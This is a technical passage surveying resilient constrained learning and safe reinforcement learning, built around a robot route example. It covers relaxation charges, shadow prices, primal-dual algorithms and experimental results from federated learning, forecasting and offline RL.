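maximise J_R(π) − h(u) over π and u ≥ 0, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u

For any fixed u, the best achievable return is V*(d + u), so the problem is to choose u to maximise V*(d + u) − h(u). The slope of this objective is the shadow price minus the marginal charge h′(u), so the maximum is where the two are equal.

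With several limits, u and λ* become lists with one entry per limit, and the condition becomes ∇h(u*) = λ*(u*). Hounie and colleagues prove that any relaxation satisfying this equation is an equilibrium, using the same supergradient inequality that makes λ* a price. An equilibrium at zero relaxation, however, may not satisfy the equation. For example, if the designer charges 3 per bump and the price at the nominal budget is 2, the equilibrium is u* = 0 even though the two values differ.

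### The robot with a quadratic charge

Suppose the designer charges h(u) = αu², so the marginal charge is 2αu. A larger α makes relaxing more expensive.

| Nominal budget | α | Relaxation u* | Final budget | Multiplier 2αu* | Return | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

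In the first row, the price is 2 and the marginal charge is 4u, so the relaxation stops at u = 0.5, where the two are equal. In the second row, the marginal charge is u, which has risen only to 1 when the budget reaches the corner at 4. The relaxation stops there because the price drops from 2 to 0.25, below the marginal charge.

The last two rows start with a budget of 0.5, which no route can meet. With α = 2, the designer relaxes past the smallest feasible budget, 1, because the price between 1 and 2 is 6 and the marginal charge doesn't reach 6 until u = 1.5. With α = 10, the marginal charge is already 10 at u = 0.5, above the price of 6, so the designer relaxes the limit only enough to make the problem solvable.

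Where the curve of best achievable reward against budget has a corner, the multiplier depends partly on the penalty the designer sets for relaxing the limit. At a budget of 4, every λ from 0.25 to 2 is optimal, and a penalty with α = 0.5 selects λ = 1. Another unit of budget would add only 0.25 to the reward, so reading this multiplier as the value of relaxing the limit would overestimate that value fourfold.

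A quadratic charge also relaxes every limit with a positive price at least slightly, because the marginal charge starts at zero. A designer can prevent this by adding a linear term, as in h(u) = wu + αu². The budget then rises only if the price exceeds w. With w = 1 and α = 2, the robot's nominal budget of 3 rises only to 3.25.

### Several limits at once

When the quadratic penalty for relaxation is the same for every limit, each limit is relaxed by λᵢ*/(2α), so the method relaxes the limits with the highest shadow prices most. Suppose the two robots from the shared-budget example now have separate budgets of 3 each, with shadow prices of 2 and 1. With α = 2, the first robot's budget rises by 0.5 and the second's by 0.25.

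Conflicting limits show more clearly how the method divides the relaxation. When routes A to D take 9, 5, 3 and 2 minutes, the robot can't average both 2 bumps and 4 minutes. Bumps and minutes add up to at least 7 on every route, so the two relaxations must add up to at least 1. Let x be the share of trips on C, with the rest on B. The limits then need relaxations of 2x bumps and 1 − 2x minutes, and the designer maximises

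8 + 4x − α[(2x)² + (1 − 2x)²]

For α = 2, the solution is x = 0.375. The bump limit rises by 0.75 and the time limit by 0.25, with multipliers of 3 and 1. The bump limit rises more because relaxing it lets the robot use route C, which has a higher reward. As α grows, the reward matters less and both relaxations approach 0.5.

Duplicating a limit reduces how far it is relaxed. If the safety office and the maintenance department both impose a limit of 3 bumps, relaxing only one has no effect, so the designer has to relax both and incurs the penalty for relaxation twice. With α = 2, each limit rises by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and each multiplier is 1.

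### Fixed penalties, clipping and weight decay

Several familiar training methods turn out to be resilient learning with a particular h. To see why, write the Lagrangian of the joint problem:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + λu − h(u)

The last two terms don't involve the policy, so one can choose the best u separately for each λ. The dual problem is then to minimise

g(λ) + max over u ≥ 0 of [λu − h(u)]

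The second part is an extra charge on large multipliers, and its form depends on h.

Suppose the relaxation cost is linear, h(u) = γu. If λ is above γ, then λu − γu grows without limit as u grows, so no such λ can solve the dual problem. If λ is at or below γ, the best u is zero and the extra term disappears. A linear relaxation cost therefore has the same effect as clipping the multiplier at γ.

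With γ = 1, the robot's multiplier stops at 1 instead of rising to 2. The robot then takes route C at a cost of 4, one unit over its nominal budget of 3. With γ = 3, the cap has no effect, and the robot keeps to its nominal budget. With γ = 2, every relaxation from 0 to 1 is equally good, because a linear charge isn't strictly convex.

A linear h is almost the same as a fixed penalty on cost, but Hounie and colleagues note that the two are equivalent only when the solution uses at least the nominal budget. A robot that maximises r − 3c takes route B, with a cost of 2 and a return of 8. With a linear h, a nominal budget of 3 and γ = 3, the robot mixes B and C and gets a return of 10, because costs within the budget are not penalised. The soft-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, also has a linear relaxation cost. It treats each training example as a separate limit and adds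 a fixed penalty per unit of violation.

Algorithms for safe reinforcement learning clipped the multiplier before anyone described clipping as a relaxation. For example, in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) kept the multiplier between 0 and a maximum they chose by trial. A maximum of 2 worked best, but removing it reduced performance by only 0.3% on average. On their six tasks with speed limits, average costs ended no more than about 3% above the limits, so the cap probably relaxed the budgets very little. On a harder task, the same cap could keep the algorithm from enforcing a budget, and the cost settings would not show it.

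A quadratic charge doesn't impose a sharp cap. For h(u) = αu², the best relaxation at a given multiplier is u = λ/(2α), and the extra term in the dual is

λ²/(4α)

This term grows faster than any straight line, so the multiplier stays finite even when no policy can meet the nominal budget. At a budget of 0.5, the robot's dual function is 2 − 0.5λ once λ exceeds 6, so it falls without limit as λ grows. With α = 10, the function to minimise in that range becomes 2 − 0.5λ + λ²/40, which is smallest at λ = 10.

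Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, derive the same term, with β/2 in place of α, and point out that it works like weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's parameters a little at every step. Here it shrinks the multiplier. For a step size η, dual ascent becomes

λ ← [(1 − η/(2α))λ + η(J_C − d)]₊

The decay also damps oscillations. In the model with only routes B and C, the robot's cost and multiplier circled the solution without converging. With α = 2 and very small steps, each cycle is about a third smaller than the last, and the multiplier settles at 2 with a cost of 3.5.

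The published version of this update uses a decay of 1/β, without the step size η. If λ takes plain gradient steps, this omission penalizes relaxation much less than the designer intended. With a nominal budget of 3, α = 2 and η = 0.1, the budget would rise by 1 instead of 0.5.

### Training with three updates

In practice, the algorithm of Hounie and colleagues keeps u as a separate variable and repeats three updates:

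1. Improve the model for several steps on the objective with the current multipliers as penalties.
2. Adjust each relaxation: u ← [u − η_u(h′(u) − λ)]₊. The relaxation grows while the multiplier exceeds the marginal charge and shrinks when it doesn't.
3. Adjust each multiplier: λ ← [λ + η_λ(cost − d − u)]₊. This is dual ascent with the relaxed budget.

If all three stop changing while the relaxation is positive, the second update implies that λ = h′(u), and the third implies that the cost equals the relaxed budget. As with plain dual ascent, λ is then a shadow price only if the model is also optimal for that λ.

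The two extra step sizes, η_u and η_λ, need some tuning, but perhaps not much. Hounie and colleagues tried twelve combinations of them on one of their image-classification tasks, and the average accuracy stayed between 80.9% and 81.8%.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the error that comes from using a limited model and a finite sample. Let P be the best value of the joint problem when any function is allowed, and D the value of the dual problem with the actual model and data. With high probability,

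|P − D| ≤ [h(u* + Mν) − h(u*)] + Mν + (1 + Δ)ξ

Here ν measures how closely the model can approximate any function, M is how fast the losses can change with the model's output, and ξ is the sampling error. Δ is the larger of two sums of multipliers, one from the true average losses and one from the sample. In the first term, every limit is relaxed by a further Mν. For small ν and a single limit, this term is about h′(u*)Mν, which equals λ*Mν at the equilibrium. A large multiplier therefore magnifies modelling errors, as in the reinforcement learning bound of Paternain and colleagues. It also magnifies sampling errors, so if relaxation reduces Δ from 50 to 2, the last term shrinks by a factor of 17.

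The theorem compares only optimal values, so it does not bound how far the relaxation found in training is from u*, or how much the trained model exceeds its relaxed limits.

### When a correct limit is too strict for the data

A hard limit can lead an algorithm to choose a worse model even if the limit is set correctly. Hounie and colleagues construct a problem with four candidate models, where the best acceptable one has a loss of 0.0625 and meets its limits exactly. In any finite sample, however large, random error makes this model appear to break one of them, so a strict algorithm rejects it and chooses a model with a loss of about 0.104 or 0.125.

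Relaxing the limits slightly would make the right model feasible again. Relaxing one of them by about 0.5 would also allow a model with a loss of only 0.031 that truly violates the limit. Adding a penalty of half the squared relaxation to the loss distinguishes the two models. The penalty is almost zero for the right model, which needs only a tiny relaxation, but about 0.125 for the unacceptable one, which brings its total to 0.156. With a large enough sample, the resilient version therefore finds the right model with high probability.

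At a budget of 2, the robot would lose only a little reward from such an error, because it can mix routes, but a system that has to pick one option would lose much more.

### What the experiments found

In their first set of experiments, Hounie and colleagues applied resilient constrained learning to federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. They used 100 clients and required each client's loss to be no more than 0.1 above the average. They made three of the ten image categories rare by keeping only 10% or 20% of their training pictures. The limit was hardest to meet for clients with many pictures from these categories, and the method relaxed their limits the most.

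Hounie and colleagues compared resilient constrained learning with an earlier method that kept the limits fixed. They ranked the clients by test accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank. In the last two columns, the first figure is for fixed limits and the second is for relaxed ones.

| Images | Rare pictures kept | Ranks that improved | Largest gain (points) | Largest drop (points) | Average accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst client (points) |
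|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 10% | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 | 81.5 → 81.5 | 35.8 → 46.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 20% | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 82.4 → 82.6 | 32.0 → 41.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 | 92.6 → 93.4 | 28.6 → 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 | 93.8 → 94.4 | 28.6 → 45.8 |

Most ranks gained a little and a few lost a lot. In the third row, average accuracy rose by 0.8 points while the gap between the best and worst client grew by 22. Because the comparison is by rank, it doesn't show how any particular client fared.

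The second set of experiments tested whether the method can handle limits that don't suit the data. Hounie and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after rotating, shifting or rescaling the images. They always required a low loss on all three kinds of altered image, although at most one kind matched the training images.

| Alteration in the data | Accuracy without limits (%) | With fixed limits (%) | With relaxed limits (%) |
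|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | 94.49 | 94.55 | 95.38 |
| Partial rotation | 96.25 | 96.90 | 97.19 |
| Shift | 94.64 | 93.74 | 95.21 |
| Rescaling | 97.47 | 97.92 | 98.20 |
| None | 98.45 | 98.74 | 98.86 |

On shifted digits, fixed limits lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and relaxed limits raised it by about 0.6. The relaxations were much smaller for alterations that were present in the data than for the others. A large multiplier was therefore a useful sign that a limit didn't fit the problem. Augerino, a method designed to discover such alterations, was more accurate on fully rotated digits (97.78%) but less accurate in the other four cases.

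The form of the penalty for relaxing limits affected accuracy in some cases. In three tests on altered clothing images, a linear penalty gave 86.1%, 86.9% and 85.0% accuracy, and a quadratic norm gave 85.4%, 86.7% and 84.9%. Only the first of these differences is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Penalizing only the largest relaxation gave clearly lower accuracy in all three tests, at 82.9%, 85.5% and 83.4%.

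### Who bears the cost of relaxing?

Relaxing the wrong invariance limits did no harm because those limits protected nobody, but the federated limits protected clients with unusual data. The shared model could serve these clients well only by doing worse for everyone else, so their limits had high shadow prices and the method relaxed those limits most. Hounie and colleagues say the method should sacrifice outliers to benefit the majority. A high shadow price is a poor reason to relax a limit that exists to protect a minority from this trade.

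Fixed limits don't always protect outlying clients either. On the CIFAR10 test data, some of these clients exceeded their loss limits by more under fixed limits than under relaxed ones. Hounie and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, since a model can meet a very strict limit on its training data and still break it on new data. Nevertheless, the accuracy gap between the best and worst clients was wider with relaxed limits in all four settings.

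A designer can respond by making the charge steep for limits that must hold. In the conflict between bumps and minutes, suppose the coefficient α is 10 for bumps and 1 for minutes. The bump limit then rises by only about 0.18, to 2.18, and the time limit by about 0.82. When both coefficients were 2, the bump limit accounted for three quarters of the relaxation.

The same formula gives the steepness needed for a chosen tolerance. To keep a relaxation below ε, the marginal charge at ε must be at least the shadow price there, which for a quadratic charge means

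α ≥ λ*(d + ε)/(2ε)

If the robot's nominal budget is 3 and the manager will accept at most 3.1, α must be at least 2/0.2 = 10. When no policy can meet the nominal budget, the relaxation must be at least the smallest possible violation, however large α is. With a nominal budget of 0.5, for example, raising α from 10 to 100 leaves the relaxation at 0.5 but raises the multiplier from 10 to 100. A very large α can therefore bring back the huge multipliers that the method was meant to avoid.

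Separate coefficients also require the designer to know in advance whom to protect. One alternative is to penalize only the largest relaxation, whichever limit it belongs to. Hounie and colleagues also tried this in federated learning, on the clothing images with 10% of the rare pictures.

| What the charge depends on | Average accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst client (points) |
|---|---|---|
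| Sum of the relaxations | 93.3 | 49.5 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 93.4 | 50.6 |
| Largest relaxation only | 92.7 | 28.1 |

Penalizing the largest relaxation returned the gap to about its level under fixed limits, 28.6 points, but lost most of the gain in average accuracy. If a limit must always hold, the designer can exclude it from relaxation. Training may then fail to find a feasible model, but the failure will be visible.

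### Forecasting and unrolled transformers

A version for reinforcement learning appeared later in 2023, and other researchers have used the method in supervised problems with many limits. A forecasting model that is accurate on average may still do badly at particular times, so *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) limits the error separately at each future step. In one run predicting exchange rates 720 steps ahead, the model exceeded its fixed limits from step 341 onwards, although the multipliers kept growing. After relaxation, the multipliers were smaller and the model came closer to meeting its limits overall. Its errors on new data also improved, with a lower peak around step 150.

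The paper covers 288 combinations of model, dataset and forecast length. On average, limits reduced the variation in error across the forecast by 3.5% compared with ordinary training. Relaxing the limits helped some models more than others. In some cases, a model met its limits in training but still had the same uneven pattern of errors on new data, which relaxation can't correct.

In the 2026 work on transformers, the networks behind language models, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues set a limit for each layer: it has to reduce the expected loss by a given fraction compared with the layer before. They add a quadratic relaxation because nobody knows beforehand whether a network can do this at every layer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without these limits and had another model judge the answers. The two versions were equally good with clean inputs, but with heavy noise added, the judge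 preferred the version trained with limits about 70% of the time.

These results support the limits on layers, but they don't isolate the effect of relaxing them, because the comparison network had no limits. Relaxation also didn't guarantee stable training. In one video-denoising task, a network with limits ended with an error of 131, against 19 for the same network without them. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute such cases to problems with the multipliers' convergence.

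In their video experiments, they also reset every relaxation to zero after each pass through the data, because relaxations tended to start high and then fall slowly. This happens because the model breaks many limits early in training, which raises the multipliers, and the second update then raises the relaxations. A relaxation read too early can therefore be far too large, as can an early multiplier.

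### Choosing a charge instead of a budget

In resilient learning, the designer still has to judge how much harm to accept, but makes much of that judgement when choosing h rather than d. The table shows the robot's final budget for different combinations of d and h, where h is quadratic.

| Nominal budget | Final budget, α = 10 | Final budget, α = 2 | Final budget, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
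| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 4.06 | 4.25 |

With α = 10, the final budget stays close to the nominal budget when the nominal budget is comfortably feasible. With α = 0.5, nominal budgets of 2, 3 and 4 all lead to final budgets between 4 and 4.25. The final budget is then much more sensitive to a mistake in α than to one in the nominal budget.

One way to choose α is to ask how much reward would justify the next bump when the robot is already one bump over its nominal budget. If the answer is 4 units, then 2α × 1 = 4 and α = 2. This amount of reward is the willingness to pay, w, from the rule for choosing a budget, except that it now rises as the relaxation grows. The appropriate α depends on the units of reward and cost. Doubling all rewards doubles it, and recording costs in tenths of a bump divides it by 100. Using a single α for limits on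 both bumps and minutes therefore implicitly sets how many minutes are as bad as a bump.

The shape of h also determines how far a faulty reward can relax the budget. With a linear charge of 2.5 per bump, the bug that gives route D a score of 25 would again relax the budget from 3 to 8. With a quadratic charge and α = 2, the same bug raises the final budget only from 3.5 to about 3.7.

With a fixed budget, everyone knows the limit before training starts. No choice of the relaxation cost h can reproduce this advantage, because the final limit then depends on what the robot turns out to be able to do. The designer should therefore publish the final budget, d + u*, alongside the nominal budget, d, so that people who rely on the limit know which number applies.

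## What changes when the same method is applied to reinforcement learning?

Ding and colleagues applied resilient learning to CMDPs, where its theory needs fewer assumptions. Hounie and colleagues had to assume that the best loss is a convex function of the relaxation. In a CMDP, the corresponding property, the concavity of V*(d), holds because return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so a resilient equilibrium exists without any further assumption about the task. Ding and colleagues also give two training algorithms with guarantees, but they tested them only on small problems.

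### Slack is needed only after relaxing

Ding and colleagues need Slater's condition to hold only for some relaxation of the budgets. No route fits a nominal budget of 0.5, but if the designer relaxes it by 1.5, route A has a slack of 1. That slack is enough for strong duality in the joint problem of choosing the policy and the relaxation, so training can start from a budget that no policy can meet. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the same kind of relaxation to fine-tuning language models with a separate loss limit for each training example. A large enough relaxation makes each limit feasible, however large the model's loss on that example.

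The earlier ceiling on the multiplier also carries over, with the charge subtracted from each return:

λ* ≤ [best value of J_R − h(u), minus its value for the policy with slack] / slack

With a charge of 2u², the robot's best joint value at a nominal budget of 0.5 is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. Route A with a relaxation of 1.5 has a value of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 and a slack of 1, so the multiplier is at most (3.5 + 2.5)/1 = 6, which is its exact value. A designer who doesn't know the best joint value can use the highest possible return, 13, in its place and get an upper bound of (13 + 2.5)/1 = 15.5.

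### Signs and the shape of the charge

In Ding and colleagues' notation, a negative ξ relaxes a limit, so u = −ξ. Their condition ∇h(ξ) + λ = 0 is the same as h′(u) = λ*, which means that the marginal charge equals the shadow price.

Their Definition 1 calls h concave, but h has to be convex. The text just before the definition introduces a convex charge, and the existence proof relies on convexity. If h were concave, the marginal charge for relaxation and the shadow price would both fall as the budget grew. They could then cross several times, and some of those crossings could be the worst choice nearby instead of the best.

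Another difference is that ξ can be positive, so the method can also tighten a budget. Suppose the designer charges 3 units of reward per bump added to the budget and credits 3 per bump removed. At a nominal budget of 3, the robot would tighten to 2, because removing that bump would lose it 2 units of reward but earn a credit of 3. With a linear charge like this, the starting budget no longer matters, and the method becomes the willingness-to-pay rule with w = 3. The quadratic charge in the experiments gives no credit for tightening, so the budget can only stay the same or grow.

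### One round of training

The simpler algorithm, ResPG-PD (resilient policy gradient primal-dual), starts with equal probabilities for all actions, no relaxation and a multiplier of zero. In each round, it makes three updates with the same step size η, all based on the values from the previous round.

1. Policy: in each state, add ηQ(s, a) to the probability of each action, then move to the nearest set of valid probabilities. Q(s, a) is the expected penalised return, r − λc, from taking action a and then following the current policy.
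2. Relaxation: u ← u − η(h′(u) − λ), within a fixed range.
3. Multiplier: λ ← λ + η(J_C − d − u), between zero and a cap.

In this example, the robot has a nominal budget of 0.5, with η = 0.01 and a charge of 2u². It starts by choosing each route a quarter of the time, at an average cost of 3.75. Since λ is zero, the first policy update ignores cost. It lowers the share of A from 25% to about 18% and raises the share of D to about 29%. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × (3.75 − 0.5) = 0.0325. The relaxation stays at zero in this round because the price it responds to was still zero, and it starts to grow in the next round.

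The algorithm of Hounie and colleagues uses the same relaxation and multiplier updates, but trains the model for several steps between these updates. ResPG-PD takes only one small policy step before it updates the multiplier again, so the policy and multiplier can oscillate.

### The prediction step

In the two-route model, where the robot uses only B and C, the policy and the multiplier circle the solution when the steps are very small. With steps of realistic size, they spiral outward, because each update moves along a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. With a step size of 0.1 and no relaxation, the distance from the solution grows by about 2% per update until the policy or the multiplier reaches the edge of its range.

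The second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, corrects for this by looking ahead. Let ẑ stand for the current policy, relaxation and multiplier together, and F(z) for the direction in which the three updates would move from a point z. Each round makes a prediction from the last direction and then takes the actual step using the direction at the predicted point:

zₜ = ẑₜ + ηF(zₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = ẑₜ + ηF(zₜ)

The algorithm then moves both results back into the valid range if necessary. The direction at the predicted point is further round the circle, so it points slightly inwards. In the two-route model with the same step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 2% per update. Because the prediction reuses the previous direction, each round needs only one new evaluation of the policy. Methods that look ahead in this way are called optimistic, which is what the "O" in the algorithm's name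 stands for.

### What the guarantees cover

Ding and colleagues run ResPG-PD for T updates with a step size of 1/√T, and they bound the average shortfall in the objective (return minus charge) and the average violation of the relaxed budgets. Both averages are at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates. The proof requires that the marginal charge of h not change too abruptly and that the multiplier be capped at twice its theoretical ceiling.

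Rounds that stay under the budget can offset rounds that exceed it. If the robot alternated between B and C with a final budget of 3, the average violation would be zero, although every second policy would exceed the budget by one bump. The proof averages the occupancy measures of all T policies to obtain a near-optimal policy, which may not be any of the policies that training produced.

For ResOPG-PD, the guarantee covers the current policy itself. The squared distances of the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier from the set of optimal solutions shrink in proportion to 1/t after t updates. This makes the multiplier at the end of training a usable price, which ResPG-PD doesn't guarantee. The result needs stronger assumptions: the charge must be strongly convex, which rules out a linear one, the agent must have some chance of starting in every state, and all optimal policies must visit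 any given state equally often.

The step size must also be very small. For a problem with one limit, five actions and γ = 0.9, the published formula requires a step size below 0.0005. The experiment on a problem of this size used 0.2, which is at least 400 times as large. The algorithm still converged, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Three small experiments

The first experiment used a randomly generated CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions. The initial requirement was a benefit of at least 8, but no policy could achieve more than 5.56, so the requirement had to be relaxed by at least 2.44. Ding and colleagues calculated the exact solution separately and compared both algorithms with it for charges of αξ², with α = 0.03, 0.2 and 1. ResOPG-PD converged in all three cases. ResPG-PD converged for the two larger values but kept oscillating at 0.03. As expected, a larger α led to less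 relaxation.

Ding and colleagues attribute ResPG-PD's good behaviour at large α mainly to the strong convexity of the charge. The relaxation step contains the term −2αηu, which pulls u back towards zero and damps the oscillation. The policy and multiplier steps have no such term, so almost nothing damps the oscillation when α is small. Setting u directly to λ/(2α), as in the weight-decay version of dual ascent, might help because that decay gets faster as α shrinks. The experiments didn't test this variant.

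The second task resembles the three-region task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. An agent earns reward in a central location and must also spend time in two outer ones. With γ = 0.9, a run contains 10 discounted steps. The agent initially needed 7 units of benefit from the first outer location, which provides 1 unit per step, and 9 from the second, which provides 1.2. No policy could meet both requirements in 10 steps, because together they take 7 + 7.5 = 14.5.

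In this task, lowering the first requirement by one unit frees one step for the centre, and lowering the second by one unit frees 1/1.2 of a step, so the shadow prices are 1 and about 0.83. With α = 0.1, the marginal charge for a relaxation u is 0.2u. Setting this equal to each shadow price gives relaxations of 5 and about 4.2.

| | First outer location | Second outer location |
|---|---|---|
| Initial requirement | 7 | 9 |
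| Shadow price | 1 | 0.83 |
| Relaxation | 5 | 4.2 |
| Final requirement | 2 | 4.8 |
| Discounted steps spent there | 2 | 4.0 |

The agent spends the remaining 4.0 steps in the centre. At these prices, a step is worth exactly 1 in every location, so all policies tie, as they did in the original task. ResPG-PD oscillated on this task, while ResOPG-PD settled on a nearly optimal policy.

The third experiment extended the task to a 10 × 10 grid with three areas and the same initial requirements. Without relaxation, ResOPG-PD produced a policy that neglected the area that earns reward. The multipliers of requirements that cannot be met keep rising, which would explain this. With relaxation and α = 0.08, the policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

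This comparison shows that relaxing an impossible requirement is better than insisting on it, but not that the method beats a simpler remedy, such as finding the feasible range first and choosing requirements within it. All three problems were small enough to store a separate probability for every state and action, and the algorithms used exact values for return and cost. None was a standard safety benchmark or used a neural network. Ding and colleagues leave for future work learning from samples and function approximation, which neural networks require.

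### Keeping the price active after training

Resilient training settles on one final budget, but a designer may want to change the budget later, which would make the old multiplier wrong. If the robot's budget falls from 3 to 1.5, the shadow price rises from 2 to 6. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that changing the limit after training destabilises the multipliers and can make the optimisation diverge, so that each new limit requires full retraining.

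*Learning to Slice Wi-Fi Networks* (2024) points out that a change in the limits changes only the optimal multiplier, so an agent that has already learned what to do at every multiplier does not need retraining. The paper's method trains one model on many multipliers, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, and keeps updating the multiplier while the network operates. When a limit changes, these updates move the multiplier to the new shadow price, and the policy changes with it. The multipliers used in training must cover a wide enough range. For example, a robot trained only on multipliers up to 5 would not have learned to use route A, which it needs at a budget of 1.5.

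The multiplier λ also takes time to reach its new value. With a step size of 0.1, the robot would keep taking route B for about 80 trips while λ rose from 2 to 6, and would cause about 40 more bumps than the new budget allowed. A larger step size shortens this delay but makes λ fluctuate more afterwards.

*BECON* (2026) avoids the delay by training a neural network to output the multiplier for the current budget and context. If training were exact, the output would equal the shadow price at every budget. But BECON limits the cost of each step instead of the total, so its multipliers are prices of per-step budgets. A sigmoid also keeps the multiplier strictly between zero and a maximum Λ, so the price of an unused budget can never be exactly zero. Near either end of that range, the multiplier changes slowly during training because the sigmoid flattens. At 99% of Λ, its slope is about 4% of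 its slope at the midpoint.

### Policies that respond to the budget directly

An agent can also observe its remaining budget, and then it needs no price when it acts. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) develops such a method, BCRL, for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data. BCRL first ignores the reward and estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. It then trains the agent to maximise reward using only actions whose lowest future cost fits the remaining budget. These cost estimates don't depend on the reward or the policy being trained, so there is no multiplier to oscillate.

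Suppose the robot is allowed 6 bumps over two trips. It can take route C first, because that causes 4 bumps and the next trip causes at least 1. It then takes B with the 2 bumps left, for a total reward of 20, the same as an even mix of B and C would average over two trips. But for a single trip with a budget of 3, BCRL excludes route C, so the robot takes B and earns 8 instead of the mix's average of 10. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can exclude policies that would meet an average budget.

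Chance events complicate the bookkeeping. If an unlucky event makes the lowest future cost exceed what is left, no permitted action remains. BCRL therefore tracks an adjusted budget δ, which it updates after each step to

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ

Here V_C(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new state, and Q_C(s, a) is the lowest expected cost of the action just taken. The first term gives the agent enough budget to continue from the new state, and the second carries over the surplus. The adjusted budget therefore rises after bad luck and falls after good luck. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this keeps the expected cost within the original budget, but individual runs can exceed it.

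They tested BCRL on 38 offline tasks against four other methods that accept different budgets. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one of them, CAPS, a wrapper around existing algorithms that switches between policies according to the current limit. Each cell below gives the average normalised reward, then the average cost as a fraction of the budget.

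| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41, 3.18 | 0.54, 1.07 | −0.06, 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.60, 1.01 | 0.74, 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |

Only CAPS and BCRL stayed within budget on average in all three groups. BCRL earned much more reward than CAPS on the MetaDrive driving tasks and almost the same reward in the other two groups. Individual results varied widely. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 of the budget with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been far over the limit. The results also combine three budgets per task, so they don't show how closely the agent followed each one.

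Other recent methods give the cost limit to a generative model. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates plans with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, and conditions it on the limit. It uses the limit directly because learned cost classifiers correlated poorly with the true cumulative cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single policy for many limits, but the training also includes a cost penalty whose coefficient adjusts automatically.

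Several methods likewise use a multiplier to train the policy but only a budget afterwards, so a user who changes the budget never sees a price. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to adapt to unfamiliar tasks from its own recent experience, without changing its parameters. At the start of each episode, the agent receives the full budget as its allowance for future cost, and training penalizes episodes that exceed it. The learned prices for Lamb and colleagues' language-model agents also affect only the training reward. These agents' improvements carried over to budgets that were absent from training and, without retraining, to a new benchmark.

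### Scheduling a budget without pricing it

Some methods change the budget by a rule that doesn't depend on what extra budget is worth. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a limit on the next action, based on the remaining time and the context. If such a rule divided the budget evenly, a robot with 6 bumps left for two trips could use at most 3 on each. It would take route B twice and earn a total reward of 16, whereas taking C once and B once would earn 20. A per-step limit can prevent isolated dangerous actions, but it may waste budget that would be more valuable at another time.

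*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) changes the budget during training instead. A new policy usually far exceeds its budget, which makes the multiplier rise sharply and then oscillate. The method therefore starts with a temporary budget equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to d, at a speed the designer chooses. The final budget is d whatever the shadow price, whereas in resilient learning a higher shadow price leads to a larger final budget.

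The multiplier can still equal the shadow price once the temporary budget has reached d and training has converged. Before that, it estimates the shadow price at the temporary budget. If the designer lowered the robot's budget slowly from 8 to 3, an accurate multiplier would stay at 0.25 until the budget reached 4 and then rise to 2. A designer who stopped at a temporary budget of 4.5 and used the multiplier from that point would underestimate the shadow price at the intended budget by a factor of eight.
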